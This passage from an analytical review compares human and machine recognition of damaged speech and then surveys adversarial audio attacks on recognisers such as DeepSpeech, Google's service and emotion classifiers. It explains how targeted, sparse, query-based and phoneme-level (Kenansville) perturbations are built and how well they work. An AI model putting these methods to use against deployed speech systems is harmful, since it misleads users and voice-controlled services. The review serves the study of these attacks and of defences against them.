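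Losing whole phonemes can't be the main cause of errors when the damage is mild, though, because Google's service got 26% of words wrong when hardly any phonemes had disappeared. Partial damage, mistakes on the clean files and abrupt cuts probably all contributed. Abrupt cuts produce clicks. Srinivasan, O’Neill and Patro (2026), in *Effects of Stimulus Complexity on the Phonemic Restoration Effect*, faded each edge of their gaps over 2 ms to reduce these, but Abdullah and colleagues mention no such smoothing. Clicks are still unlikely to be the main cause, because for the same share deleted, 20 ms pieces create about 1.75 times as many cuts as 35 ms pieces, yet they caused fewer errors in every column.

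Shortening the gaps stops helping the recognizer once they are much shorter than a frame. Switching a sound on and off spreads each of its frequencies by about 1/w hertz in either direction, where w is the length of the gap in seconds. A 20 ms gap gives a spread of 50 Hz, which barely affects the resonances of a vowel, but a 1 ms gap gives 1,000 Hz, enough to blur neighbouring resonances together. At the extreme, setting a random half of the individual samples to zero is equivalent to halving the volume and adding a hiss that follows the loudness of the voice and has as much energy as the remaining speech.

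Adolfi and colleagues also ran two tests that rearranged the samples without removing any. In the first, they shuffled the samples within short windows, and the recognisers failed once the windows reached about 2 ms. In the second, they reversed the samples within each window. People understand such speech perfectly with windows of 5 to 50 ms and partly with windows of more than 100 ms, and the recognisers closely followed that pattern. Both operations move nearly every sample, but reversal preserves the strength of each frequency within the window, while shuffling destroys it. Recognisers depend on that frequency pattern far more than on the original order of the samples.

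### What people do with a missing sound

People can understand a sentence with a missing phoneme, sometimes without noticing the loss. In 1970, the psychologist Richard Warren replaced a short section of a recorded sentence with a cough. According to *On the Use/Misuse of the Term 'Phoneme'* (2019), listeners could not detect that anything was missing. Researchers call this phonemic restoration. Later work found that words after the gap can also influence what people hear in it.

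The cough matters because it could plausibly have covered the missing sound, which silence could not have done. Warren later proposed that restoration has two stages, according to *Phonemic restoration of interrupted locally time-reversed speech*. In the first, the listener hears one continuous signal behind the interruption, which also happens with sounds other than speech. In the second, knowledge of the language helps the listener identify what was said.

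Adding noise can therefore make damaged speech easier to understand. The same paper cites an experiment by Powers and Wilcox in which filling 333 ms gaps with noise as loud as the speech raised the intelligibility of sentences by 15%. Miller and Licklider found no such gain for lists of isolated words, which give listeners much less context for inferring the missing part.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested how much the gain depends on the speech material. They played interrupted speech to 25 young adults with normal hearing, removing half of each recording in regular gaps of 250 or about 167 ms. The gaps were either silent or filled with noise that had the average spectrum of speech and was 5 dB louder than the remaining speech. For three of the five sets of material, listeners had a small choice of answers, such as a call sign and a number. For the other two, they had to repeat varied sentences.

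Filling the gaps with noise instead of silence improved understanding in all five sets, but by very different amounts. This difference explained 6% of the variation in scores for the simplest material, after a statistical adjustment, and 51% and 58% for the two sets of open sentences. The simple material was easier in every condition, so it probably left less room for improvement. In open sentences, listeners also recognised words in some positions more reliably than in others.

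How well people understand interrupted speech also depends on training and room echo. Benard and Başkent (2013), in *Perceptual Learning of Interrupted Speech*, trained people on interrupted sentences to test whether filling the gaps with noise helps only because silent gaps sound strange. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, such training improves understanding with and without noise, and noise still helps afterward. They also describe an earlier experiment in a simulated echoing room, where people understood speech better with silent gaps than with noise, probably because echoes of the voice already filled the gaps.

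### Do recognisers fill gaps in the same way?

Recognisers can also use context, but Adolfi and colleagues found that the ones they tested differed clearly from people in how they handled silence. The researchers sped speech up, cut it into short stretches and inserted silence between them, which removes no further speech and restores something like the original rhythm. People understand heavily sped-up speech much better when the silences make up for the lost time, but every recogniser got steadily worse as the silences grew.

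Silent gaps therefore seem to harm these recognisers even when they replace no speech. Adolfi and colleagues attribute the difference to mechanisms that people have and the networks lack, perhaps brain rhythms that track syllables. A simpler possibility is that the training recordings rarely contained silence in the middle of a word. The researchers doubt that different training would be enough to remove the difference, but they did not retrain any of the models to test this.

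Other evidence on how recognisers handle gaps is more limited. *Speech Recovery for Real-World Self-powered Intermittent Devices* (2021) studies self-powered devices that work intermittently, so their recordings contain many silent segments. It reports that these segments raise the word error rate above the 21% for clean speech, and that reconstructing the missing sound lowers it again. The improvement shows that the gaps caused errors, but it does not show phonemic restoration, because the software filled them with new speech and not just masking noise.

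When a gap is long enough to contain whole words, the remaining sound may not hold enough information for anyone to recover them. *Read My Lips* (2026), a paper on restoring speech with the help of video, gives one example with two words silenced and another with ten. Given only the sound, Whisper got words wrong in both. The authors chose these examples to illustrate their repair method, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

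*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared how well native speakers of British English, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that learns its own features from raw samples, understood speech in continuous noise. Recognisers now do remarkably well in noise and sometimes better than people, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a University of Zurich article about the study. That result does not necessarily extend to gaps. *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Weerts, Rosen and colleagues, 2021) tested several recognisers with standard hearing experiments and found that all of them used some features of sound differently from people, although newer and more accurate systems tended to come closer.

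### Which results can be compared?

The sixteen deletion results can be compared directly, since only the share deleted and the piece length changed. The white-noise result can be compared with them with some caution. The same researchers ran both tests on the same recognition service, with the same number of single-word files, but they may have drawn a different set of 100 words for each test.

Comparing deletions with spikes is much riskier, because the deletion percentages refer to a whole file containing one word, and the spike percentages to one phoneme within a sentence. If a recogniser had an independent 26% chance of getting each word wrong, 95% of ten-word sentences would contain at least one error, although context from the surrounding words would lower that figure in practice.

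The human and machine results can be compared only by the shape of their curves. Srinivasan and colleagues counted correctly identified keywords, Adolfi and colleagues used the word error rate, and Abdullah and colleagues counted misheard words. Adolfi and colleagues also took their human curves from earlier experiments rather than playing their own recordings to people. Their work supports the claim that similar gap lengths are difficult for people and some recognisers, but it cannot show how many more errors a recogniser makes than a person who hears the same damaged sentence.

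## How few samples are enough when a computer chooses the changes?

Spikes, hiss and random deletions probably alter many samples that hardly affect recognition. In an optimised attack, the choice of samples and the size of each change matter more than the number of samples altered. Most research on this question dates from 2018 to 2024, and the work on full sentences attacked DeepSpeech, an older recogniser than Whisper.

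### A small change to every sample

Carlini and Wagner let their program alter the whole recording. It looks for the list of changes δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

where t is the attacker's chosen text and ℓ is a penalty that falls as the recogniser's probability for that text rises. The constant c sets the balance between a quiet perturbation and a successful one. The program computes the gradient for every sample, adjusts them all slightly and repeats this up to 5,000 times. After each success, it lowers the limit on the largest change and tries again, until it finds no further solution.

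The researchers used 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and chose ten wrong texts at random for each. The attack produced the chosen text exactly every time. On average, the largest change was 31 dB below the peak of the speech. In a recording that peaks at 10,000, that is about 280, or one thirty-fifth of the height of the spikes that Abdullah and colleagues used.

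Each extra character in the chosen text required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, while a perturbation more than 45 dB quieter than the speech was enough to make DeepSpeech return no text. Producing a chosen text also required repeated adjustments. When the researchers followed the gradient in a single large step, the penalty fell at first but levelled off before the chosen text appeared. A single step could still cause some wrong transcription.

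Random noise too weak to change the transcript of ordinary speech was enough to stop the perturbations from producing the chosen text. Making the attack withstand such noise required a perturbation about 10 dB louder. The method is still a standard reference, and *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), a paper on defending recognisers, describes it among the main attacks.

### Why part of the audio can stay the same

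Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, argued that an attacker doesn't need to alter every sample. They also attacked DeepSpeech with full access to its internals, and their argument starts from the way CTC assigns a probability to a text:

Pr(p | y) = Σ_π ∏_i yⁱ(π_i)

Here an alignment π is a list of symbols, one per time step, that yields the text p under the CTC merging rules described earlier. The network gives symbol π_i at time step i the probability yⁱ(π_i). The probability of an alignment is the product of these probabilities, and the probability of the text is the sum over all its alignments.

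An invented example with four time steps shows why part of the product can stay fixed. The speaker said "cup", and the attacker wants the system to transcribe it as "cap".

| Time step | Output for the original audio | Output for the altered audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c 0.9, blank 0.1 | the same |
| 2 | u 0.8, a 0.2 | a 0.8, u 0.2 |
| 3 | u 0.6, a 0.2, blank 0.2 | a 0.6, u 0.2, blank 0.2 |
| 4 | p 0.9, blank 0.1 | the same |

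For the original audio, two alignments produce "cup". The alignment c-u-u-p has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.39, and c-u-blank-p has 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.13, for a total of 0.52. The total for "cap" is 0.06. Changing the two middle steps reverses these totals, even though the factors for "c" and "p" stay at 0.9. Liu and colleagues generalise this by dividing the n factors of each product into m that the attack changes and n − m that it leaves alone.

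The argument shows that a partial change can be enough, but it does not establish how many samples must change. It concerns time steps, while the fractions in the experiments count samples, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how their program picked the samples. If it picked 5% of them at random, the chance that a 20 ms step of 320 samples contained no altered samples would be 0.95³²⁰, or less than one in ten million, so practically every step would contain altered audio. DeepSpeech is also a recurrent network, so its output at one step depends on earlier steps, and leaving a stretch of audio untouched does not keep its factors exactly constant.

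### Extra weight on the letters that are still wrong

An attack slows down as the transcript gets closer to the chosen text. Liu and colleagues counted the letters that still had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach that text. Going from three edits to two took 7.5% of the total time, from two to one 15.4%, and from one to none 32.2%. The last three edits therefore took more than half of the time, although most of the perturbation was already good enough by then.

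Carlini and Wagner had noticed a related inefficiency in the ordinary CTC penalty. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already returns "ABCX", the penalty still pushes the program to make the "A" more like an "A". They designed a penalty that excludes letters that are already correct, which reduced the average peak of the perturbation from −31 to −38 dB. But it required a successful attack as a starting point, and it guaranteed success only against greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol at each step.

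Liu and colleagues' program can apply its correction at any stage. It compares the current transcript with the target, finds the time steps that produce the wrong letters and traces them back to intervals in the audio. It then multiplies the perturbation in those intervals by 1.2. Once the attack has succeeded, the program periodically reduces the size of its adjustments to avoid changing the audio more than necessary.

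With 75% of the samples altered, this attack succeeded on all 100 Common Voice clips. The SNR averaged 31.9 dB, and the peak of the perturbation was about 47 dB below that of the speech, compared with 38 dB for Carlini and Wagner's improved version. One recording took 251 seconds, compared with about an hour for Carlini and Wagner. The gap depends partly on how time is counted, because Carlini and Wagner could process ten recordings at once on the same type of graphics card, cutting the time to a few minutes each.

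Liu and colleagues' result was quieter because they searched better or used a different penalty for audible changes, not because they altered fewer samples. Carlini and Wagner's program could also have chosen any perturbation that alters 75% of the samples, by setting the remaining changes to zero. Liu and colleagues' penalty included the differences between neighbouring samples, which discourages isolated spikes. It gave the highest SNR of the four penalties they compared, but only by 1.7 dB over the next best.

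### Fewer samples and more resistance to noise

Liu and colleagues then added random noise to the finished recordings and checked whether DeepSpeech still returned the attacker's exact text. The noise shifted each sample by up to 5, 15 or 30, presumably in 16-bit units. In a recording that peaks at 10,000, a shift of 5 is 66 dB below the peak.

| Attack | Survived noise of ±5 | Survived ±15 | Survived ±30 |
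|---|---|---|---|
| All samples (Carlini and Wagner's method) | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| 75% of samples | 42% | 18% | 6% |
| 30% of samples | 58% | 21% | 11% |
| 5% of samples | 71% | 40% | 27% |
| All samples, optimised to withstand ±30 noise | 74% | 29% | 4% |
| 75% of samples, optimised to withstand ±30 noise | 85% | 30% | 9% |

With about 100 recordings per row, each figure could be off by up to ten points, but the first four rows rank in the same order at every noise level. Under the strongest noise, even the attacks tuned on such noise worked less often than the one that altered 5% of the samples.

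These percentages measure resistance to noise, not the success of the original attack. Liu and colleagues caution that altering a very small fraction of the samples lowers both the SNR and the success rate. They report neither figure for 5% of samples, and the perfect success rate applies only to 75%. Their formulas divide the number of successful attacks and the number that survived noise by the same total. Taken literally, this would mean that at least 71% of attacks succeeded at 5%. If they added noise only to recordings on which the attack had already worked, the success rate could have been lower.

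Liu and colleagues attribute the resistance to the recording keeping most of its samples intact, which makes it behave more like the original, so noise is less likely to disrupt it. The lower SNR suggests a simpler explanation. If the program may alter only a few samples, it has to change each of them more, and noise that shifts a sample by 5 matters less to a change of several hundred than to a change of 50. Carlini and Wagner also needed a louder perturbation to make their altered recordings resistant. A test at equal SNR would distinguish the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues did not run one.

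### How much larger must the changes be?

A rough calculation shows what altering fewer samples costs. For small changes, the effect on the recogniser is approximately the sum, over all altered samples, of the size of the change times the gradient at that sample. Suppose one attack changes every sample by an amount a, and another changes only a fraction q of them by an amount b. If the chosen samples have r times the average gradient, the two attacks have the same effect when

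b = a / (q · r)

and the energy of the second perturbation is 1 / (q · r²) times that of the first. The table applies this to a fraction of 5%.

| Gradient of the chosen samples, relative to the average | Size of each change, relative to a | Energy of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (a random choice) | 20 times | 13 dB higher |
| 4.5 times | 4.5 times | about equal |
| 10 times | 2 times | 7 dB lower |

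Altering randomly chosen samples therefore lowers the SNR a lot, while altering the most influential ones may lower it only a little. Liu and colleagues observed the drop in SNR that would be expected if the samples they altered were not much more influential than average.

Influence seems to be concentrated in a few samples. *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) plots DeepSpeech's gradients for a two-second clip and three target phrases. Only 5% of the samples, or 1,600 of 32,000, had gradients that reached 80% of the largest, and most gradients were close to zero.

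Wang and colleagues based an attack on this observation. It uses the network's output scores but has no access to its parameters, so it cannot calculate the gradients directly. It slightly changes groups of samples, keeps the groups that bring the output closest to the target and splits them into smaller ones. The attack succeeded on 98% of clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 99% of those from Common Voice. It needed 27% fewer queries than the best earlier method and achieved a 31% higher SNR.

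But a complete attack may need to alter more than 5% of the samples. Wang and colleagues say that the influential samples change as the attack proceeds. A program that alters a small group in each round may therefore have altered a much larger share by the end. Their measures of success include queries, SNR and word errors, but not the final share of samples altered.

An attacker who wants to avoid notice may also have little reason to minimise the share of samples changed. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) points out that the ear responds to energy, not to the size of individual sample changes, so a perturbation with small changes may be plainly audible, while the speech may completely mask one with larger changes. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used this masking to hide perturbations, confirmed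 the result in a listening study, and still obtained the chosen sentence every time. They report that people could easily hear the perturbations in earlier targeted attacks.

Speech masks changes more easily when they are spread over many samples. An isolated change adds energy at all frequencies, including those where the speech is too weak to cover it, as in the vowel example earlier. To keep the added sound's spectrum beneath that of the speech, a program needs to coordinate changes to many neighbouring samples.

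### Attacks on single words and emotions

Some attacks that limit the number of altered samples target classifiers, which assign one label to a whole clip. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a model that recognises one-word commands such as "yes", "no" and "stop". Their program added random noise to a random subset of the samples, then refined the noise with a genetic algorithm. In each round, it kept and combined the altered copies that the model scored highest for the wrong word, and occasionally added new noise.

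The program altered only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample could change by more than 255. For a recording that peaks at 10,000, this limit is about 32 dB below the peak, close to the average in Carlini and Wagner's first experiment. The researchers tried to turn each of 500 one-second clips into nine other words and succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts. When any wrong word counted as a success, they succeeded every time. In a listening test, 23 people gave the original word in 89% of their responses and the attacker's word in only 0.6%.

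Alzantot and colleagues do not state how large the subset of altered samples was, and combining two copies with different altered samples could enlarge it. Their result shows that small changes to some of the samples can fool this model, but it does not give the success rate for a known fraction of altered samples.

*STAA-Net* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports the fraction of samples altered in attacks on models that recognise a speaker's emotion. It trains a second network, the generator, to produce two lists for each recording. One gives the size of the change at each sample, and the other marks each sample to alter with a 1 and the rest with a 0. Multiplying the two lists sample by sample gives the perturbation. During training, a penalty on the number of ones pushes the generator to alter fewer samples.

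The table shows results on recordings held back from training, which cover seven emotions in Italian and four in English. Emo18 is a small network, and wav2vec 2.0 is the much larger speech model mentioned earlier, adapted here to recognize emotions. For comparison, the researchers also tested an attack that follows the gradient for each recording separately and another that alters a single sample.

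| Recordings and model | Generator: samples altered | Generator: success | Gradient attack: samples altered | Gradient attack: success | One sample: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, Emo18 | 6% | 79% | 10% | 68% | 0% |
| Italian, wav2vec 2.0 | 13% | 76% | 23% | 99% | 0.1% |
| English, Emo18 | 25% | 71% | 29% | 80% | 0% |
| English, wav2vec 2.0 | 5% | 65% | 16% | 92% | 0% |

The share of samples altered is averaged over successful attacks only, so it may understate the share needed for difficult recordings. The gradient attack succeeded more often in three of the four cases but altered more samples each time. Because the attacks differ in both method and the fraction of samples altered, the table cannot show how much each additional sample raises the success rate.

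Even the smallest fractions are many samples. The Italian recordings last six seconds, so 6% of one is about 6,000 samples. Altering one sample almost never worked, but the researchers also limited the size of the change, to 0.05 for the Italian recordings. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, that is about 1,600 in 16-bit units, compared with 10,000 for the spikes in the earlier vowel example. The failure of the one-sample attack is therefore only weak evidence that a full-height spike would fail.

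Liu and colleagues altered as little as 5% of the samples five years before the study that Chang and colleagues describe as the first, to their knowledge, to explore sparse attacks on audio. *SIGMA* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study under review, shares three researchers with Chang's. It uses maps of which inputs matter most to an emotion model to decide where to make changes. The researchers calculate a map once and can reuse it against other models.

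The inputs in *SIGMA*, however, are speech features from another network, not samples. An attacker would still have to find a sound wave that produces the altered features. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to do this with a speech recogniser's features, but the reconstructed sound was too noisy for listeners.

*Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (2025) examines local changes to audio that fool systems for detecting events such as alarms or footsteps. According to the paper, altering a whole clip usually works better, but it degrades the sound and can change the system's output for other parts of the clip. Altering only the stretch that contains the target event avoids much of this, but gives the attacker no control over the surrounding audio, which also influences the result. The paper's method therefore alters only that stretch and adds optimisation steps to keep the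 other outputs unchanged.

### Why success on labels does not carry over to sentences

The command model is a classifier that chooses one of twelve labels for each clip (ten words, "silence" and "unknown"). To turn "yes" into "no", an attacker has to raise the score for "no" above the other eleven. DeepSpeech chooses among 28 symbols (26 letters, a space and the blank) 50 times a second, so a two-second clip has 28¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁵, possible sequences. Many sequences produce the same text, but only a tiny fraction produce the text the attacker wants.

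The attack must also get all the letters right at the same time. If it had an independent 87% chance of producing each letter, it would get a 20-character text entirely right only 6% of the time. In practice, the letters are not independent, and a good search keeps working on those that are still wrong, but random changes that fix one letter can easily spoil another.

Alzantot and colleagues left open whether their genetic search could produce whole sentences. Wang and colleagues tested another genetic attack on DeepSpeech, with targets such as "OK Google", and it usually failed even after 300,000 queries. Their own attack succeeded on similar clips, so suitable perturbations existed, but the genetic attack usually failed to find them.

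An emotion model combines evidence from the whole recording, so an attacker may need to change samples throughout it to outweigh the original evidence. A transcript contains many separate words, so if an untargeted attack succeeds by causing one wrong word, changing a single short sound may be enough. The 5% to 25% of samples that Chang and colleagues altered could therefore be far more than an attacker needs to cause one transcription error, but far too few to produce a chosen sentence.

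## Why does it matter which phoneme is changed, and does the error spread?

An attacker who needs to get only one word wrong can alter a single speech sound and leave the rest of the sentence alone. The main attack of Abdullah and colleagues can work this way and requires no knowledge of the recogniser's internals. It is called Kenansville, after a town in Florida whose name one recogniser returned for an altered recording of the words "no evil".

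### Removing the weakest components

Abdullah and colleagues suspected that recognisers depend on faint components of speech that human listeners don't need. Their program splits the audio into components, removes those below a threshold and rebuilds the sound wave from the rest. If the recogniser transcribes the altered audio the same way as the original, the program raises the threshold to remove more. If the transcripts differ, it lowers the threshold to preserve sound quality. This binary search halves the remaining range of thresholds at each step and needs at most 15 queries.

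The attack has two versions. In the DFT version, the components are sine waves at fixed frequencies. A 31 ms window of 496 samples has 249 of these frequencies, about 32 Hz apart. In the other version, singular spectrum analysis (SSA) derives the components from the recording by comparing overlapping stretches of audio and finding the wave shapes, called eigenvectors, that account for most of the variation. The weakest eigenvectors mostly add fine detail and noise.

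To compare phonemes, the researchers searched for the threshold each one needed. To see how altering a single phoneme affected the whole sentence, they skipped the search and dropped half the components in one 31 ms window.

The vowel from the spike example suggests why this might affect software more than a listener. The range above 5 kHz contains 37.5% of that vowel's frequency components but only 0.1% of its energy. Dropping the weakest half of the components would remove almost everything in this range, and the vowel would probably sound much the same. But log-mel features reflect proportional changes, so removing 99% of a band's energy lowers its value by 20 dB, however faint the band was. The damage is brief, because at most one 25 ms frame fits entirely inside a 31 ms window. The other affected frames also contain unaltered sound, which partly fills the gaps in the spectrum.

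Abdullah and colleagues also applied the attack to recordings of 1,000 common words. All five recognisers tested eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong, at distortion levels where the researchers considered the audio still intelligible. The researchers argue that an attacker may not need to query the target, since audio that fools a robust recogniser should also fool a weaker one. They estimate that words altered to fool Google's Phone model would fool the other recognisers 42% to 87% of the time.

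The authors calculated these percentages by counting how many of the altered words were at least as distorted as the average word that had fooled the other recogniser, not by playing the words to that recogniser. This method assumes that the amount of distortion determines whether an attack succeeds. Later tests of Kenansville on newer recognisers produced much weaker results.

### Are vowels easier to attack?

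Under the DFT version, Abdullah and colleagues found vowels more vulnerable than other phonemes in every recogniser they evaluated. Attacks on vowels succeeded more often and at lower thresholds. They concluded that all phonemes were about equally vulnerable under SSA.

Their charts support the first conclusion better than the second. Each chart ranks 50 or 51 sounds, including 20 vowels, by the threshold needed for a successful attack. If vowels were no different from other sounds, about ten would be among the 25 sounds with the lowest thresholds.

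| Recogniser | Vowels among the 25 easiest sounds, DFT | Vowels among the 25 easiest sounds, SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Normal) | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Wit | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

For Google's model, vowels tend to be among the most vulnerable phonemes under both versions. The thresholds under SSA may differ too little for the order to matter, but the ranking changes clearly only for Wit, Facebook's speech service. Some phonemes' positions are probably also based on very few examples. The syllabic "ng" that some speakers use in "Washington", for instance, is rare, and it has the lowest threshold in three of the four rankings and the highest in the fourth.

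The paper suggests that vowels might be vulnerable because they are the most common phonemes in English and because their resonances, called formants, are highly structured. Recognisers may therefore have learned specific formant patterns too rigidly.

The frequency of vowels is the weaker explanation. The reduced vowels of unstressed syllables, such as the first sound in "about", are the most common vowels in English, but they rank below almost all the full vowels in success rate for Google's model. The common consonants "n", "t" and "s" are also in the less vulnerable half of the ranking. Stress may matter more, since full vowels often carry the stressed syllable of a word, but the study did not test this.

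The formant explanation is also incomplete. Formants are the strongest parts of a vowel, and the attack removes the weakest, so the formants should mostly survive. If recognisers have learned vowels too rigidly, they must also have learned the faint sound around the formants.

Abdullah and colleagues explain why vowels were especially vulnerable to the DFT version but not to SSA by noting that many recognisers compute their features with a DFT. Removing DFT components therefore changes those features directly, while a single eigenvector mixes several frequencies, and removing it may not eliminate any of them. This could explain why the two versions behave differently, but not why vowels are the phonemes most vulnerable to the DFT version. Fricatives such as "s" have most of their energy above 1 kHz, so the attack would mainly remove their frequencies below that, a range that covers 35% of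 the mel scale. A vowel loses the range above 5 kHz, which covers 17%. On this basis, fricatives should be more vulnerable than vowels.

A recogniser that learns its features from raw samples, such as wav2vec 2.0, would be a better test. If vowels were equally vulnerable there, DFT-based features could not be the reason. The study does not describe any of its recognisers as working this way, although the internals of the commercial ones are unknown.

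### Errors elsewhere in the sentence

Altering one phoneme often changed more than one word. Abdullah and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the transcripts of the original and altered audio, where 1 means each word appears the same number of times in both. After the DFT attack on a single phoneme, the average similarity was 0.36 for Wit, 0.4 for DeepSpeech-1, 0.7 for DeepSpeech-2 and 0.78 for Google's Normal model.

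The authors' explanation is that recognisers use the words they have already transcribed to infer the next one. An attention decoder, for example, assigns a text of n words the probability

P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, x)

where x is the audio and wᵢ is the word at position i. A wrong word therefore becomes part of the evidence for every later word.

Suppose someone says "pour tea", and an attack on the first sound makes the recogniser transcribe "pour" as "door". The second word is unaltered, and based on its sound, the recogniser scores "tea" at 0.8 and "key" at 0.2. In this simplified example, it multiplies each score by how likely that word is after the previous one.

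| Previous word | Likelihood of "tea" and "key" from context | Combined probability of "tea" |
|---|---|---|
| pour | 0.9 and 0.1 | 97% |
| door | 0.1 and 0.9 | 31% |

After "door", the recogniser chooses "key", although nobody altered that word. If the sound had favoured "tea" by 0.95 to 0.05, the recogniser would still have chosen "tea", with a probability of 68%. Clear speech can therefore stop an error from spreading, and errors should spread furthest when the audio is ambiguous or the recogniser relies heavily on context.

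In the paper's examples, however, errors also appear before the altered word. In "the emperor had a mean temper", the researchers altered the start of "temper", the last word. Google's model returned "syempre Hanuman Temple", with every earlier word wrong as well. In "then the choreographer must arbitrate", they altered the first "o" of "choreographer", and the output was "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". The two words before the altered one disappeared, while the two after it were correct.

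Changing a phoneme can cause errors in earlier words because many recognisers do not finalise each word immediately. They may keep several candidate sentences and choose between them after processing more of the audio, or use networks that process the recording in both directions. Wit made a different kind of error, replacing whole sentences with single words. It transcribed one eleven-word sentence as "nope" and another sentence as "stop", perhaps because it treated the whole recording as a short command.

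Context can also limit the effect of an alteration. In their 2019 preprint, Abdullah and colleagues compared the internal signals of DeepSpeech-2 for original and altered recordings of single words, dividing the size of the difference at each of 13 layers by the size of the original signal. The relative difference was largest in the early convolutional layers, which extract features from short stretches of sound, and fell sharply in the recurrent layers, which combine information over time. Enough of the difference still reached the output to change the transcript. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that the convolutional layers were the main source of the vulnerability, but a large relative change in one layer does not necessarily affect the output more than a small change in another.

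The preprint also reports no visible relationship between the type of phoneme altered and the spread of errors. The 2021 version omits this passage. The finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that vowels are more vulnerable. If attacks on vowels caused errors more often, they should also have lowered the average similarity, unless dropping half of the components caused errors for almost every phoneme.

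### Why did the recognisers differ?

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the difference between the two DeepSpeech versions to their features. DeepSpeech-1 uses mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compressed form of log-mel features, while DeepSpeech-2 applies convolutional layers to a spectrogram.

A language model could also explain the difference, since it gives an error another way to spread. The version of DeepSpeech-2 in the study had none. Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) report in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* that DeepSpeech normally adds a language model built from 220 million English sentences, but Abdullah and colleagues do not mention whether they used it with DeepSpeech-1. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause.

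The authors suggest that Google's model scored higher because its recurrent layers may give less weight to earlier words, but this is a guess, since they had no access to the model. Google's model may instead have recognised the altered phoneme correctly more often, leaving no error to spread.

### How many words went wrong?

Abdullah and colleagues convert the cosine similarity scores into numbers of words by assuming a ten-word sentence. They say that one altered phoneme can make Wit mistranscribe the next seven words and can make Google's model mistranscribe two of the next ten. But these scores don't show where the wrong words are, and they also reflect errors in the altered word and the words before it.

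The conversion also depends on the type of error. Suppose a sentence has ten different words. If the recogniser replaces k of them with new words, the similarity is 1 − k/10. If it omits k words and adds none, the similarity is √(1 − k/10). The same score therefore corresponds to more errors when words are omitted than when they are replaced.

| Recogniser | Cosine similarity | Wrong words if replaced | Wrong words if omitted |
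|---|---|---|---|
| Wit | 0.36 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| DeepSpeech-1 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| DeepSpeech-2 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Google (Normal) | 0.78 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

Averages also don't show how the errors are distributed. If half of Google's transcripts were unchanged, the other half must have averaged 0.56 for the overall score to be 0.78. Wit's score of 0.36 could mean that most sentences lost about two thirds of their words. It could equally mean that 64% of sentences were transcribed as badly as "nope" and the rest were perfect. Reporting the share of sentences with any error and the word error rate would have distinguished these cases.

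The authors conclude from these estimates that altering a vowel in every second to fifth word would be enough to make an entire utterance wrong, but they report no test of this. The effects of several altered phonemes could overlap, so adding up the damage from each could overstate the total.

### Could people still understand the altered speech?

To find out whether the attack also confused people, Abdullah and colleagues played a pre-recorded conversation of about a minute over the phone and asked participants to transcribe it. The participants did not know that parts of it had been altered. The researchers recruited 89 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 61 after excluding 23 who did not finish and five who had taken part twice.

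The researchers first judged the transcripts by hand and marked 11% as incorrect. Most of these lacked sentences from the beginning of the call, and none contained a misheard word. The researchers then compared the phonemes in each transcript with those of the original words, counting only an exact match as accurate. Mean accuracy was 0.98 for unaltered audio and 0.90 for altered audio. A paired t-test gave p = 0.024, above the threshold of 0.01 they had set, so they called the difference not significant and concluded that the alterations did not hinder comprehension.

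That conclusion is too strong. A non-significant result means only that the study did not detect a difference by its chosen standard. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the same result would have counted as evidence that the attack reduced accuracy.

The individual results, reconstructed from the published means, standard deviations and test result, fit a pattern in which 55 people transcribed both kinds of audio correctly, one got both wrong, five got only the unaltered audio right, and nobody got only the altered audio right. The estimated loss of accuracy is 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 15). An exact test, which better suits such a small number of yes-or-no results, gives p = 0.06. The evidence for a difference is therefore modest, but the results don't rule out a loss of more than ten points.

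The study was also too small to find a subtle effect. The authors report planning for an effect size of 0.05 and needing 51 participants. If they meant the usual standardised effect size, 0.05 would have required several thousand people. A sample of 51 is about right for 0.5, so 0.05 is probably a misprint.

The results do support the narrower claim that most people understood the altered parts of this conversation. The recogniser had turned "how's work going" into "posmothdro", for example. But all the participants heard the same call, and every error on altered audio involved the male voice, so a single difficult phrase could have caused most of them. The study also used the word-level attack, so it does not directly test the effect of altering one phoneme.

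Abdullah and colleagues also compared the distortion with that of an ordinary mobile call. In the SSA tests on single phonemes, the mean squared error averaged 0.0067, against 0.0181 for audio sent over a mobile network. They call this an order of magnitude less, but the ratio is only 2.7. The comparison is also weak evidence about audibility, because mean squared error ignores where in the recording and at which frequencies the distortion occurs.

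### What "phoneme-level" means in later attacks

Later phoneme-level attacks can change more than one phoneme. In *Phonemic Adversarial Attack against Audio Recognition in Real World*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) computed a short noise and repeated it from the beginning of a recording to the end. The noise worked best at about 0.2 seconds, more than twice the length of an average phoneme. At that length, a three-second sentence contains 15 copies, and practically every sample changes.

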